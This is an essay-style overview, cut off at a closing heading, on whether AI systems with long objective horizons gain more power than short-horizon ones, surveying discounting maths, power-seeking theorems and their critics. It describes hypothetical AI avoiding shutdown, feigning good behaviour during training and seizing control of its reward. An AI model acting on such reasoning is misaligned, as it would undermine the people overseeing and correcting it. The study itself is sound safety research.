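# Whether long-horizon, goal-directed AI systems gain more influence than short-horizon ones

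## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence systems differ in how far ahead they plan and in how distant their goals are. A spam filter sorts one message at a time. A chess program searches many moves ahead, but its game ends within hours. Developers now also build agents, which are systems that carry out long chains of actions with little supervision. An agent can be given an open-ended objective, meaning one with no natural end, such as raising a company's value. The question is whether systems that plan far ahead toward open-ended objectives gain more influence over events than systems whose tasks or objectives end soon. The comparison includes short-horizon systems used by a person who makes the long-range plan and gives the system one task at a time.

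The question matters mainly because of loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman distinguish this from people using AI for weapons or surveillance. They argue that we should compare long-horizon AI systems with people assisted by short-horizon ones, since people facing a hostile system would have AI help too. If people with short-horizon systems can compete, a developer or country gives up little by declining to build long-horizon agents. Otherwise, it may lose ground in business or war to less careful rivals, and the systems that gain influence may be the hardest to stop.

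Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that a motive to take over the world seemed to him to need goals that extend well beyond a single training run. He expects developers to train systems by trial and error over runs of a week or a month at most, which he thinks would by default produce a system that takes whatever opportunities raise its score within the run. He did not rule out that habits from short runs could carry over to long ones, and he was speaking for himself, not for Google.

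### Reinforcement learning in plain words

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Shah had in mind. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action given what has happened so far. A reward is a number that scores the system's actions, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. An episode is one bounded run, after which the training set-up resets the environment. The system acts, the set-up scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. After enough training, the policy may include moves that look bad on their own, such as giving up a queen in chess, because they tended to come before a win.

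The reward shapes the policy from outside, but it does not settle what objective, if any, the finished system pursues. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) treats the idea that training on reward produces a system that seeks reward as a substantive, still disputed hypothesis.

### Four meanings of "long horizon"

"Long-horizon" can mean any of four things when applied to a system. Task length is how long a job the system can complete, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. If an engineer needs eight hours for a repair that a system makes in ten minutes, the task length is eight hours. Lookahead is how many steps into the future a system considers when it chooses an action. Objective horizon is how far into the future the system's objective counts outcomes. Training horizon is the stretch of behaviour over which training assigns reward, often a single episode.

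Task length and objective horizon can easily differ. An agent that designs a bridge may do work that would take a human months, so its task is long. But if the objective is a design that passes review, nothing that happens to the bridge afterwards counts, and the objective horizon ends at the review. Barak and Edelman make a similar distinction between human jobs. They class architects and engineers as having short-term goals because others can judge a design on its merits, while the head of a company sets strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until they have run their course. They use "short-term" to describe how soon someone can grade the work, which is close to objective horizon and has little to do with task length.

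The gap between training horizon and objective horizon is the one that worries safety researchers most. *Scheming AIs* defines an episode as, roughly, the unit of time such that training doesn't penalise a model for ignoring what its actions cause after that time ends. This is stricter than common usage, which counts any game of chess as an episode. Under this definition, a trained system can still have an objective that extends past the end of the episode. The report reprints a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in which training pushes a robot toward location A but the robot learns the long-term objective of reaching location B. The robot goes to A while training could still modify it, and to B once training has stopped. In 2023 Carlsmith knew of no case of this arising naturally. He also complained that people move too quickly from "the model seeks the reward that training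 presses it to seek" to "the model seeks reward over all time".

### The discount factor and the effective horizon

Reinforcement learning has a standard dial for how much the future counts, the discount factor, written gamma or γ. It is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by it once more. The policy is supposed to maximise the weighted total, called the return, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

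$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where R is the reward at each step. With gamma at 0 only the next reward counts. With gamma at 1 every reward counts in full, however late it comes.

The weights add up to S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying the series by γ removes its first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, the number of steps at full weight that would match the whole discounted future. *POMRL* (2022) uses the same expression for the "effective planning horizon". The horizon grows quickly as γ approaches 1, from 10 steps at 0.9 to 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

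The effective horizon is not a wall, though. The share of the total weight that lies beyond the first n steps is γⁿ, so at a gamma of 0.99 more than a third of the weight still falls after step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that takes in all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight, which works out at the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. With ε at 1% the stricter horizon is more than four times as long:

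| Gamma | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Share of weight beyond it | Steps that cover 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 4,603 |

All of these are measured in steps, and the designer decides what counts as a step. A thousand steps last about seventeen minutes for a system that acts once a second and nearly three years for one that acts once a day.

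The discount factor, γ, can change what a system does even when the facts stay the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right-hand branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The discounted value of that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and falls back to zero at γ = 1. An agent goes right when γ is moderate and left when it is very low or very high, because a very low γ shrinks the 50 to almost nothing and a very high γ gives nearly full weight to the loss that follows.

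How far ahead an agent can plan is a separate limit from how much it discounts future rewards. In a simulation in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), an agent could collect 4 points at every step or follow a patient course that earned far more later. With the discount factor, gamma, at 0.4 or below, it always took the quick points and scored 792 in total. At 0.6 or above it behaved patiently and reached the best possible score, 33,000; at 0.5 it wavered. The agent's objective counted outcomes further ahead than its planner could search, which was only ten steps. Even the patient agent's plans sometimes switched to the quick action halfway through, because ten steps did not always leave room for a second patient manoeuvre.

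A myopic system is one whose objective counts only near-term outcomes, however capable the system is. *Human irrationality* (2021), which models short-sighted people, describes two ways to produce one. The designer can lower the discount factor, gamma, so that later rewards count for less, or can weight the next h steps equally and ignore everything after them. The difference matters for safety arguments because only the cut-off gives distant events no weight at all. With a lower gamma, they keep a small weight, which can still change a decision if the reward is very large.

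The gamma in a system's training code is not a reliable guide to its objective horizon, because designers often choose gamma for convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that with bounded rewards and a gamma below 1, the return stays finite and standard algorithms have strong convergence guarantees. Designers may also set gamma low to compensate for limited knowledge of the environment. *POMRL* finds that a planner whose world model is based on little data performs best when it plans over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate it, and that the best planning horizon lengthens as the data grow.

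### Breadth, tools and agents

"Myopic" is easy to confuse with "narrow". A narrow system is competent in only one domain, whatever its horizon. A chess engine, for example, is narrow but looks far ahead. A chatbot can answer questions on subjects from contract law to medicine and still be myopic, if its objective is only to answer the current question well.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a different distinction in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguished tool AI, which gives a person information to act on, from agent AI, which acts itself. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credits the critique with introducing the distinction, while Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces it to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky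 and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky's example of a tool, reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to discard it. He described tools and agents as instruction sets that both start by calculating the action that would maximise some parameter given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, with the likely effects and the main alternatives, while an agent executes the action. He argued that where programmers can separate the two steps, they can always choose the tool's version of the second.

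The distinction between tools and agents does not depend on time. For example, a tool can compute a forty-year pension plan, and a trading program that buys and sells within microseconds is an agent.

Agency also comes in degrees. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without being told concretely how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human intervening. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if built to pursue a particular quantifiable objective. In practice, this shows when it reliably steers toward an outcome from varied starting points and despite obstacles. Long-term planning is the degree to which developers have designed or trained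 it to make decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or to make predictions over a long time horizon.

They illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, and the user has no say in which papers it picks. They distinguish agency from autonomy. A factory robot may run for weeks with no operator, but it does only what the factory specified, so they call it autonomous without agency. The fourth characteristic is too loose for comparing horizons, because a program that forecasts population sizes for 2080 would rate highly on it without having any objective about 2080.

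Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives two narrower definitions. A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to plan how to achieve its objectives, and then carries out those plans. It has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough test, such a system could say about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge in its plans.

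Carlsmith does not require long-term objectives, and he allows planning to be "episodic", meaning that a system may have an objective only once someone gives it a task. He also draws the distinction differently from Karnofsky. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system that can only answer questions is an agentic planner if it selects its answers to promote an objective. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not an agentic planner if the text serves no objective of the model's own.

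### Influence, power held and power sought

Influence is the difference a system makes to what happens in the world, intended or not. Power is the capacity to reach many different goals, whether or not anyone uses it. Money and computing capacity are ordinary examples, and researchers have also defined a formal measure of power. A system seeks power when it chooses actions because they would increase or protect that capacity.

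A system can have a lot of influence without seeking power. Gwern gives the example of navigation apps such as Waze, which only list routes and don't control cars or traffic lights. So many drivers follow these routes that traffic patterns shift, and congestion sometimes gets worse.

Whether a system seeks power matters most for loss of control. Carlsmith compares a reactor meltdown with an adversary. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't act against the people cleaning it, as an adversary would. Harm from a system that doesn't seek power is likewise easier to limit, because the system has only the power it already holds and won't try to keep it when people intervene. This argument holds for the system itself but may understate resistance from others, since a company that depends on an influential program for revenue may resist on its behalf. Still, evidence that a short-horizon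 system has heavy influence is not automatically evidence that it threatens human control, or vice versa.

### Four hard cases

| System | Lookahead | Objective ends | Breadth | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Many moves | With the game | Narrow | None |
| Feed ranker that predicts the next click | None to speak of | With the click | Narrow | None |
| Coding agent that works for a day | Many actions | With delivery | Fairly broad | Possible |
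| Agent told to grow a business indefinitely | Varies | Never, as instructed | Broad | Likely |

A chess engine can plan well without considering anything outside chess. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, as an agentic planner. He says its relative AlphaGo has no strategic awareness, because its models don't extend beyond the Go board. The same is true of a chess engine. Searching deeper would never lead it to consider the person who might switch it off, because its model doesn't include that person.

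The feed ranker is myopic and narrow, and it does not plan. But its directness of impact is high because it decides what very many people see, with no human approving each choice. Chan and colleagues add that, depending on the training procedure, even a simple predictor can follow incentives to shift its users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. The training horizon could be one cause. Scoring the system across many visits by the same user can reward it for making that user more predictable, even though each prediction concerns one click and the stated objective does not reveal this incentive.

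The different meanings of "long horizon" can give different answers for the coding agent. A day of machine time may correspond to an afternoon of human work or to a month of it, so running time alone does not give the task length. The agent may plan across many commands while its objective ends when the code is delivered and the tests pass, in which case it fits Carlsmith's episodic planner. This is only somewhat reassuring, because extra permissions or computing power would help with many one-day jobs too, and *Scheming AIs* observes that models with objectives confined to the episode can still feign good behaviour to keep power within it. The longer the episode, the more this resembles long-range strategy. A general language model can already discuss what more computing power would bring, but it has strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense only if it uses that knowledge when it plans.

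The business agent's instruction is certainly open-ended, but its objective may not be, even though the agent looks like the clearest case and scores high on all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics. Its developers may have trained the underlying model on runs of a few days, and it may carry out the instruction as a series of separate jobs, raising this month's sales and then next month's, with no plan for the fifth year anywhere in the system. It would then be a short-horizon system with a long-running instruction. Its behaviour would give some evidence of which kind it is. An agent that gives up revenue now for a gain several years away, without being prompted, has a long objective horizon in a sense that one optimising month by month does not.

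There are two opposing views on which of these systems will matter most. Gwern argues that AI agents will outcompete AI tools, and others extend this argument to long horizons, claiming that autonomous systems with long-term goals will outcompete people who rely on AI that is less autonomous or has shorter-term goals. Barak and Edelman argue that people with short-horizon AI will keep up, because most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals.

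## Why a longer horizon should bring more power

Gaining power usually means giving up something now for a later benefit, because money, computing capacity and allies take time to build up. A system whose objective counts distant outcomes may find this worthwhile when one with a shorter horizon does not. In this section, "long horizon" refers to the objective horizon unless the text says otherwise. The arguments also depend on the system being able to plan as far ahead as its objective reaches, which is harder when events are unpredictable.

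### When an investment pays

Suppose an agent can give up 10 units of reward now for a machine that yields 1 unit at every step from the next one on. With a discount factor of γ, the machine's output is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ). The agent gains from the trade only if this exceeds 10, so γ must be above 10/11, or about 0.909. An agent with a γ of 0.9 values the output at 9 units and turns the machine down, while one with a γ of 0.99 values it at 99 units and accepts.

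If an agent doesn't discount but its task ends in T steps, the machine will yield T units before the end, so the agent buys only while T is above 10. In a task of 1,000 steps, it could spend most of its time building up machines, much as a patient agent would. But it buys nothing in its last ten steps, whereas the discounting agent gets the same answer at every step and so never reaches a point where buying stops being worthwhile.

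| Cost of an asset that yields 1 unit per step | γ must exceed | Effective horizon at that γ | Steps an undiscounted agent must have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | More than 1 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 11 | More than 10 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 101 | More than 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,001 | More than 1,000 |

The end of a task also affects whether an agent tries to keep the power it has gained. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Carlsmith's view that an agent with problematic objectives will generally have incentives to "gain and maintain forms of power". An agent whose objective ends with the task has no reason to maintain power afterward. When the task ends, it would give up its machines for even a small benefit, and it would gain nothing by defending them against people who want them back. This makes its power-seeking temporary, but during a year-long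 task it may want as much power as an agent with a longer horizon would, and the damage it does may outlast the task.

One objection is that an AI system owns nothing by default and its operators can switch it off. In the same example, if the agent has a 10% chance at each step of losing the machine for good, even an agent with a γ of 1 expects only 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9 units, so it won't give up 10 units for the machine. The risk of losing the machine lowers its value to the agent in the same way that discounting future rewards does.

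The threat of being switched off discourages a patient system from investing in ordinary assets, but it also makes protection against being switched off worth far more to that system than to a short-sighted one. Suppose the agent already has the machine and could halve the risk of losing it, to 5% a step. The machine's expected output would rise from 9 units to 19, so the agent with a γ of 1 would give up as much as 10 units for the protection, while an agent with a γ of 0.5 would give up less than 0.09.

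### A measure of power

The machine example concerns one asset and an agent with known rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to say something more general. They put a number on power, the capacity to reach many goals, and then asked when agents with different goals would move toward it. Their setting is the Markov decision process, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. They define the power of a state s as

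$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The reward function R assigns a reward to each state and is drawn from the probability distribution 𝒟. V* is the highest discounted return the agent can get from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remainder into a weighted average of reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore the average future reward an agent at s could expect if it acted perfectly on whichever reward function it was given.

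A small example shows the effect of the discount factor. State A leads directly to three absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. State B leads to a single corridor state and then to a choice of nine absorbing states. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the best of n states has an expected reward of n/(n + 1).

From A, the agent picks the best of three and stays there, so A's POWER is 3/4, or 0.75, at every γ. From B, it must first spend a step in the corridor, where the expected reward is 0.5, before it reaches the best of nine, with an expected reward of 0.9. The corridor carries a weight of 1 − γ and everything after it a weight of γ, so B's POWER is

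$$0.5(1-\gamma)+0.9\gamma = 0.5+0.4\gamma$$

B's POWER exceeds 0.75 once γ is above 0.625. At a γ of 0.5, B's POWER is 0.70 and A is the stronger position. At a γ of 0.99, B's POWER is 0.896.

In this example a long horizon favours the position with more options further away. But a longer horizon doesn't raise POWER everywhere, and can lower it where an option doesn't last. In one state from Turner and colleagues' own illustration, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state where it cannot remain. With uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 when γ is near 0 to 0.58 when γ is near 1. It falls because, when the neighbouring state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step, and this limit matters more to an agent with a longer horizon.

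### What the theorems cover

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern what is true for "most" reward functions. To test a claim, they take any distribution of rewards and look at all the ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states. The claim holds for most if at least as many of the reshuffled versions strictly favour it as strictly oppose it. The role of γ differs from result to result:

- **At every γ from 0 to 1.** If the options open from one state include a relabelled copy of all the worthwhile options open from another, the first has at least as much POWER for most distributions. Under similar conditions, an action that keeps more options open tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal.
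- **At a γ of exactly 1.** The agent now cares only about average reward in the long run, so only the states or cycles of states where it can settle matter. If one state's long-run possibilities include a copy of another's, it has at least as much POWER for most distributions. Optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of long-run possibilities and tend not to end up in any particular state that loops back to itself. Models of a task often represent shutdown as a state with no way out, so these policies tend to avoid it.
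- **At a γ close to 1.** POWER changes continuously with γ. An action that strictly seeks more POWER than another at a γ of 1 therefore still does so at any γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect what is optimal at 1 with what is optimal near it.

The results that hold for every γ don't apply to the corridor example, because no relabelling can turn A's immediate options into B's delayed ones. At a γ of 1, the delay no longer matters, so B's nine final states outweigh A's three. For uniform rewards, "close enough to 1" means anything above 0.625 in this example, but it could mean 0.9999 in another environment.

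Where extra options are available without delay, even quite short-sighted optimal agents tend to keep them open, so this part of the theory gives long horizons no special role. The argument for long horizons rests on options that take time to reach, and less has been proved about those. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others, and they describe an environment where seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

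### Optimal agents and trained ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real systems are rarely optimal and seldom see the whole state of their environment, but expected their main conclusions to carry over. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. One of their examples reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It chooses B on five of the six settings without optimising anything. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable.

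They show that retargetable procedures produce an outcome from the larger set on most settings. A living agent can reach more outcomes than a dead one, so these procedures tend to produce outcomes in which the agent stays alive. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner warns on this basis that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce real-world agents that seek power over humans.

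This largely answers the objection that the theorems apply only to perfect agents. But the answer relies entirely on a claim about "most settings", and developers don't choose settings at random. It also does little to show whether a longer horizon brings more power, because the number-reading procedure has no horizon. If retargetability is enough for a tendency toward power, the tendency does not depend on looking far ahead.

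### Random rewards and real goals

Philosophers have mostly objected to the step from reshuffled rewards to actual agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of reshuffling these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. He compares it to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more reshufflings that favour crime, but neither change makes the actual person more likely to commit one. The number of reshufflings that favour an outcome matters only if someone can show that training could easily have produced those values instead.

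Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to change. In the original model, shutdown is a single state, and agents tend to avoid it because it leaves no options. He replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that agents with most reward functions will enter Dreamland, where they might do nothing of consequence. A defender of the theorem who accepts this result must also accept that shutdown avoidance has an easy technical fix. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then the number of states is not a good guide to what such an agent would do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support.

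In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow works out what would follow if a superintelligent agent's desires really were random. He finds that the agent would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its current desires, and toward choices that offer more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The bias toward more choices later overlaps with the results on keeping options open, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias toward power in any ordinary sense.

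Stable goals matter for long horizons because a system carrying out a fifty-year plan must still have the same objective in year forty. Philosophers disagree about whether instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that it does not. Whether trained systems have lasting goals at all is a separate, empirical question.

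Tarsney is more sympathetic to the theorems. He uses finite decision trees with no discounting and treats an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Given two positions, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the one that offers everything the other does and more. If that position extends the agent's reach in every direction, as extra money or computing capacity might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some small risk to get it.

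But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the rest at 1 in 12. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, with an expected value of 1 against 0.92. An agent that cares about only one prize prefers the second, with 0.25 against 0.11, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

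Tarsney thinks the argument regains its force if an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome will do well whatever its goals are. He expects the argument to predict much less in a world with many competing powers, like the present one, where even the strongest cannot hope for that much power. So a long horizon may matter little unless the agent's abilities and circumstances also give it a realistic chance of near-absolute power.

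Something useful may also not be worth pursuing. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. Thorstad adds that an agent can pursue something without going to extremes to get it. He hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To support fears of catastrophe, the theorems would have to show that many agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and they don't show that.

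Thorstad's evidence that AI systems will have acceptable goals is weaker than his criticism. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. A model's answer in one exchange is poor evidence of how it would act in the middle of a long, scored task.

The objections to random goals also don't undermine the machine example, because it requires only an objective that the asset serves, not a claim about most possible goals. Gallow's own example of a harmless goal is delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible. Such an agent has no use for advanced technology or hoarded resources, because getting them would only delay the milk. If the goal is to keep someone supplied with milk for fifty years, buying a farm starts to make sense. Developers don't choose objectives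 at random, but they do write open-ended ones, such as raising a company's value, and money helps with that for as long as the company exists.

A long horizon doesn't determine how an agent treats other people's property. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines an earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of a universe to maximise an undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps. In one version, the agent can destroy a useful bit in one region for a unit of energy, then spend that unit to create a useful bit in another. It strips the regions it cares about less to improve the ones it cares about more. Apart from any delay, the loss and the gain both last for every remaining step, so whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the weights the agent gives the regions, not on the length of the horizon. Thorstad objects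 that human designers could simply give the human region a high weight. That may be harder than it sounds, but the difficulty would be in getting the objective right, whatever its horizon.

### Compounding and patience

Patient agents gain a further advantage when a resource can produce more of itself. Suppose two agents start with equal sums that earn 1% a month, and one spends its return each month while the other reinvests it. After ten years the second has 3.3 times its starting sum and 77% of their combined wealth, and after thirty years it has 97% of that wealth. For an agent that values each unit of spending equally, reinvesting at this rate is worthwhile only if its monthly discount factor γ is above 1/1.01, or about 0.990.

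Returns usually fall as capital accumulates, so the 1% would not last forever. But Frank Ramsey conjectured in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) that if some people discount the future more than others, society will eventually divide into a thrifty class that has all it wants and an improvident class living at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households* (1980). In his model, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital and the others live on their wages.

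Suppose one household needs a return of 3% a year to make saving worthwhile and another needs 5%. The more patient household keeps saving until capital is so plentiful that it earns only 3%. At that rate, the other household spends its capital until none is left. This result assumes that households live forever or act as if they did, that their patience never changes, that they foresee future prices correctly and that they cannot borrow against future wages. It also assumes that nobody taxes the capital away or seizes it.

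Correct foresight is a large assumption, and later work relaxes it. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies market selection, the process by which some traders gain wealth at the expense of others, when traders differ in both patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. It assumes complete markets, in which traders can make a contract on every possible event, and total resources that stay within fixed bounds. In the long run, the most patient trader takes over if all are equally accurate, and the most accurate takes over if all are equally patient. In the simplest case, how a trader fares in the long run depends on the logarithm of its discount factor minus a penalty for mistaken beliefs.

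The penalty for inaccurate beliefs can outweigh the advantage of patience. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 has an advantage of about 0.010 per period over one with a discount factor of 0.98. But if they bet on tosses of a fair coin and the patient trader believes that heads has a 58% chance, its penalty is about 0.013, so it loses to the less patient trader who knows the coin is fair. When markets are incomplete, the general result can fail, and traders with worse beliefs may survive.

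Some evidence comes from people. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Thomas Epper, Ernst Fehr and colleagues (2020) measured the patience of a large sample of middle-aged Danes in experiments with real money and compared it with their wealth in official records. More patient people ranked higher in the wealth distribution, year after year. The association remained large after the researchers accounted for income, education, school grades, parental wealth and other factors. Its direction fits the theory, but the result is far from the outcome in which one household owns everything. It is also only a correlation, found among people who had secure property and a welfare state.

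The assumption about property is the weakest one for AI systems, because an AI system's earnings normally belong to whoever operates it. A patient company can reinvest the profits from agents that each work for only one day, and its wealth will compound as well as a long-horizon system's would. The economic results then favour the company's owners, whether the software has a long horizon or a short one. They would favour a long-horizon system itself only if it could keep control of assets for years, either through people acting for it or through computing capacity that nobody could take back. The system would therefore need much of the power that compounding is supposed to bring before compounding could help it.

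### Securing the reward

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that a capable enough system would have a reason to gain that control. If developers build an advanced system to maximise its reward and at some point withhold the reward, the system then has a strong incentive to remove humans from the process, given the opportunity. They extend the argument beyond reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general, which they think would have incentives to deceive people and thwart human control.

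The discount factor, γ, strongly affects whether a system gains by trying to seize control of its reward. Suppose a system receives 1 unit of reward per step, and people will cut off the reward for good after 100 steps. At the start, the system has one chance to seize control of the reward. If it succeeds, it receives 1 unit per step forever, and if it fails, it receives nothing. If it doesn't try, its discounted total is 1 − γ¹⁰⁰ times what it would get by receiving the reward forever. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 1 − γ¹⁰⁰. That threshold is almost 100% when γ is 0.9, about 63% when it is 0.99, and just under 10% when it is 0.999.

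Two changes to the example weaken the link with long horizons. First, if the system can wait until just before the cut-off, it has nothing left to lose, so even a short-sighted system has some reason to try. A patient system still has an advantage, because it is willing to prepare from the beginning. Second, people might withhold the reward one step in every hundred instead of ending it for good. The system then already gets 99% of the maximum and should gamble only if its chance of success is above 99%. This holds however patient it is, because a longer horizon raises its potential gain and loss in the same proportion. The incentive that Cohen and colleagues describe is therefore strongest where people plan to end a system's reward permanently and the system can foresee it.

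The argument also assumes that the system seeks reward or has some other objective that people could frustrate. Training on reward does not guarantee that a system will seek it. A system that wants only the reward from its current episode has no reason to care what people do to it after the episode ends, although it may still resist them before then.

Cohen and colleagues expect tests to miss the danger. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a page by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley where Cohen is a fellow, raises the question of how to find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

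Regulators would need a way to recognise such a system. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, notes that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is the amount of computation used in training. He objects that much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation at the time of use. He would instead limit how many actions in a row an agent may take on its own, and raise the limit by one once sequences of the current length have proved very low-risk. This would restrict how long a system acts without supervision, but a system limited to ten actions at a time could still choose each one to serve a goal years away.

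## Whether foresight stops paying at long range

A patient agent gains from investing only if it can tell which investments will yield a return. In the machine example, the agent knew the machine's yield at every step and the chance of losing the machine, but nobody knows that much about the next ten years of a market or a war. Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that this limits what any system can gain by planning far ahead, however intelligent it is. They expect AI to have a much larger advantage over people in engineering than in strategy. Their main premise is about how soon lookahead stops being useful, but their conclusion is about systems with a long objective horizon, which is a different meaning of "long horizon".

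### The contest and Hypothesis 2

Barak and Edelman grant that someone will build a system that far outperforms today's humans across many fields, and that an AI able to carry out strategies lasting years is possible. They say a system has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation, in hindsight, of what the system did. They call a goal long-term if it takes planning on the scale of a world takeover, over long periods and among many other agents. Choosing stocks to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal, and maximising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term one. Their short-term systems can act as well as advise, for example by driving cars or executing trades.

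They say that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second, which is stronger, is that in several key domains, "only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful." If the second holds, a company or country that uses only short-term AI will be at a severe disadvantage.

They consider Hypothesis 2 necessary because people facing a hostile AI would have short-term AI of their own. If both sides' tools are equally good, the main difference left is who directs them. A hostile AI only slightly better than people at strategy would be a strong competitor but would not dominate.

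This contest has a long-range planner on both sides, one human and one artificial. If Barak and Edelman are right, they have shown that people could supply the long horizon, but not that short-horizon systems would do as well on their own as long-horizon ones.

Hypothesis 2 may also require a larger advantage than long-term systems need to gain influence. One commenter on the essay suggested that these systems might be only mildly better, as if they had about 50% more computing power, and that almost everyone might adopt them anyway. They would then make a great many decisions without dominating in the essay's sense. Another commenter worried that AI systems assigned to defend people might join the attacker. When Edelman asked whether this assumed that the defending systems had long-term goals, the commenter said it did. The objection therefore depends on something close to Hypothesis 2.

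The essay's case against AI strategists rests mainly on unpredictability, though it also makes claims about how developers train systems and about extracting short-term modules from long-term ones.

### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

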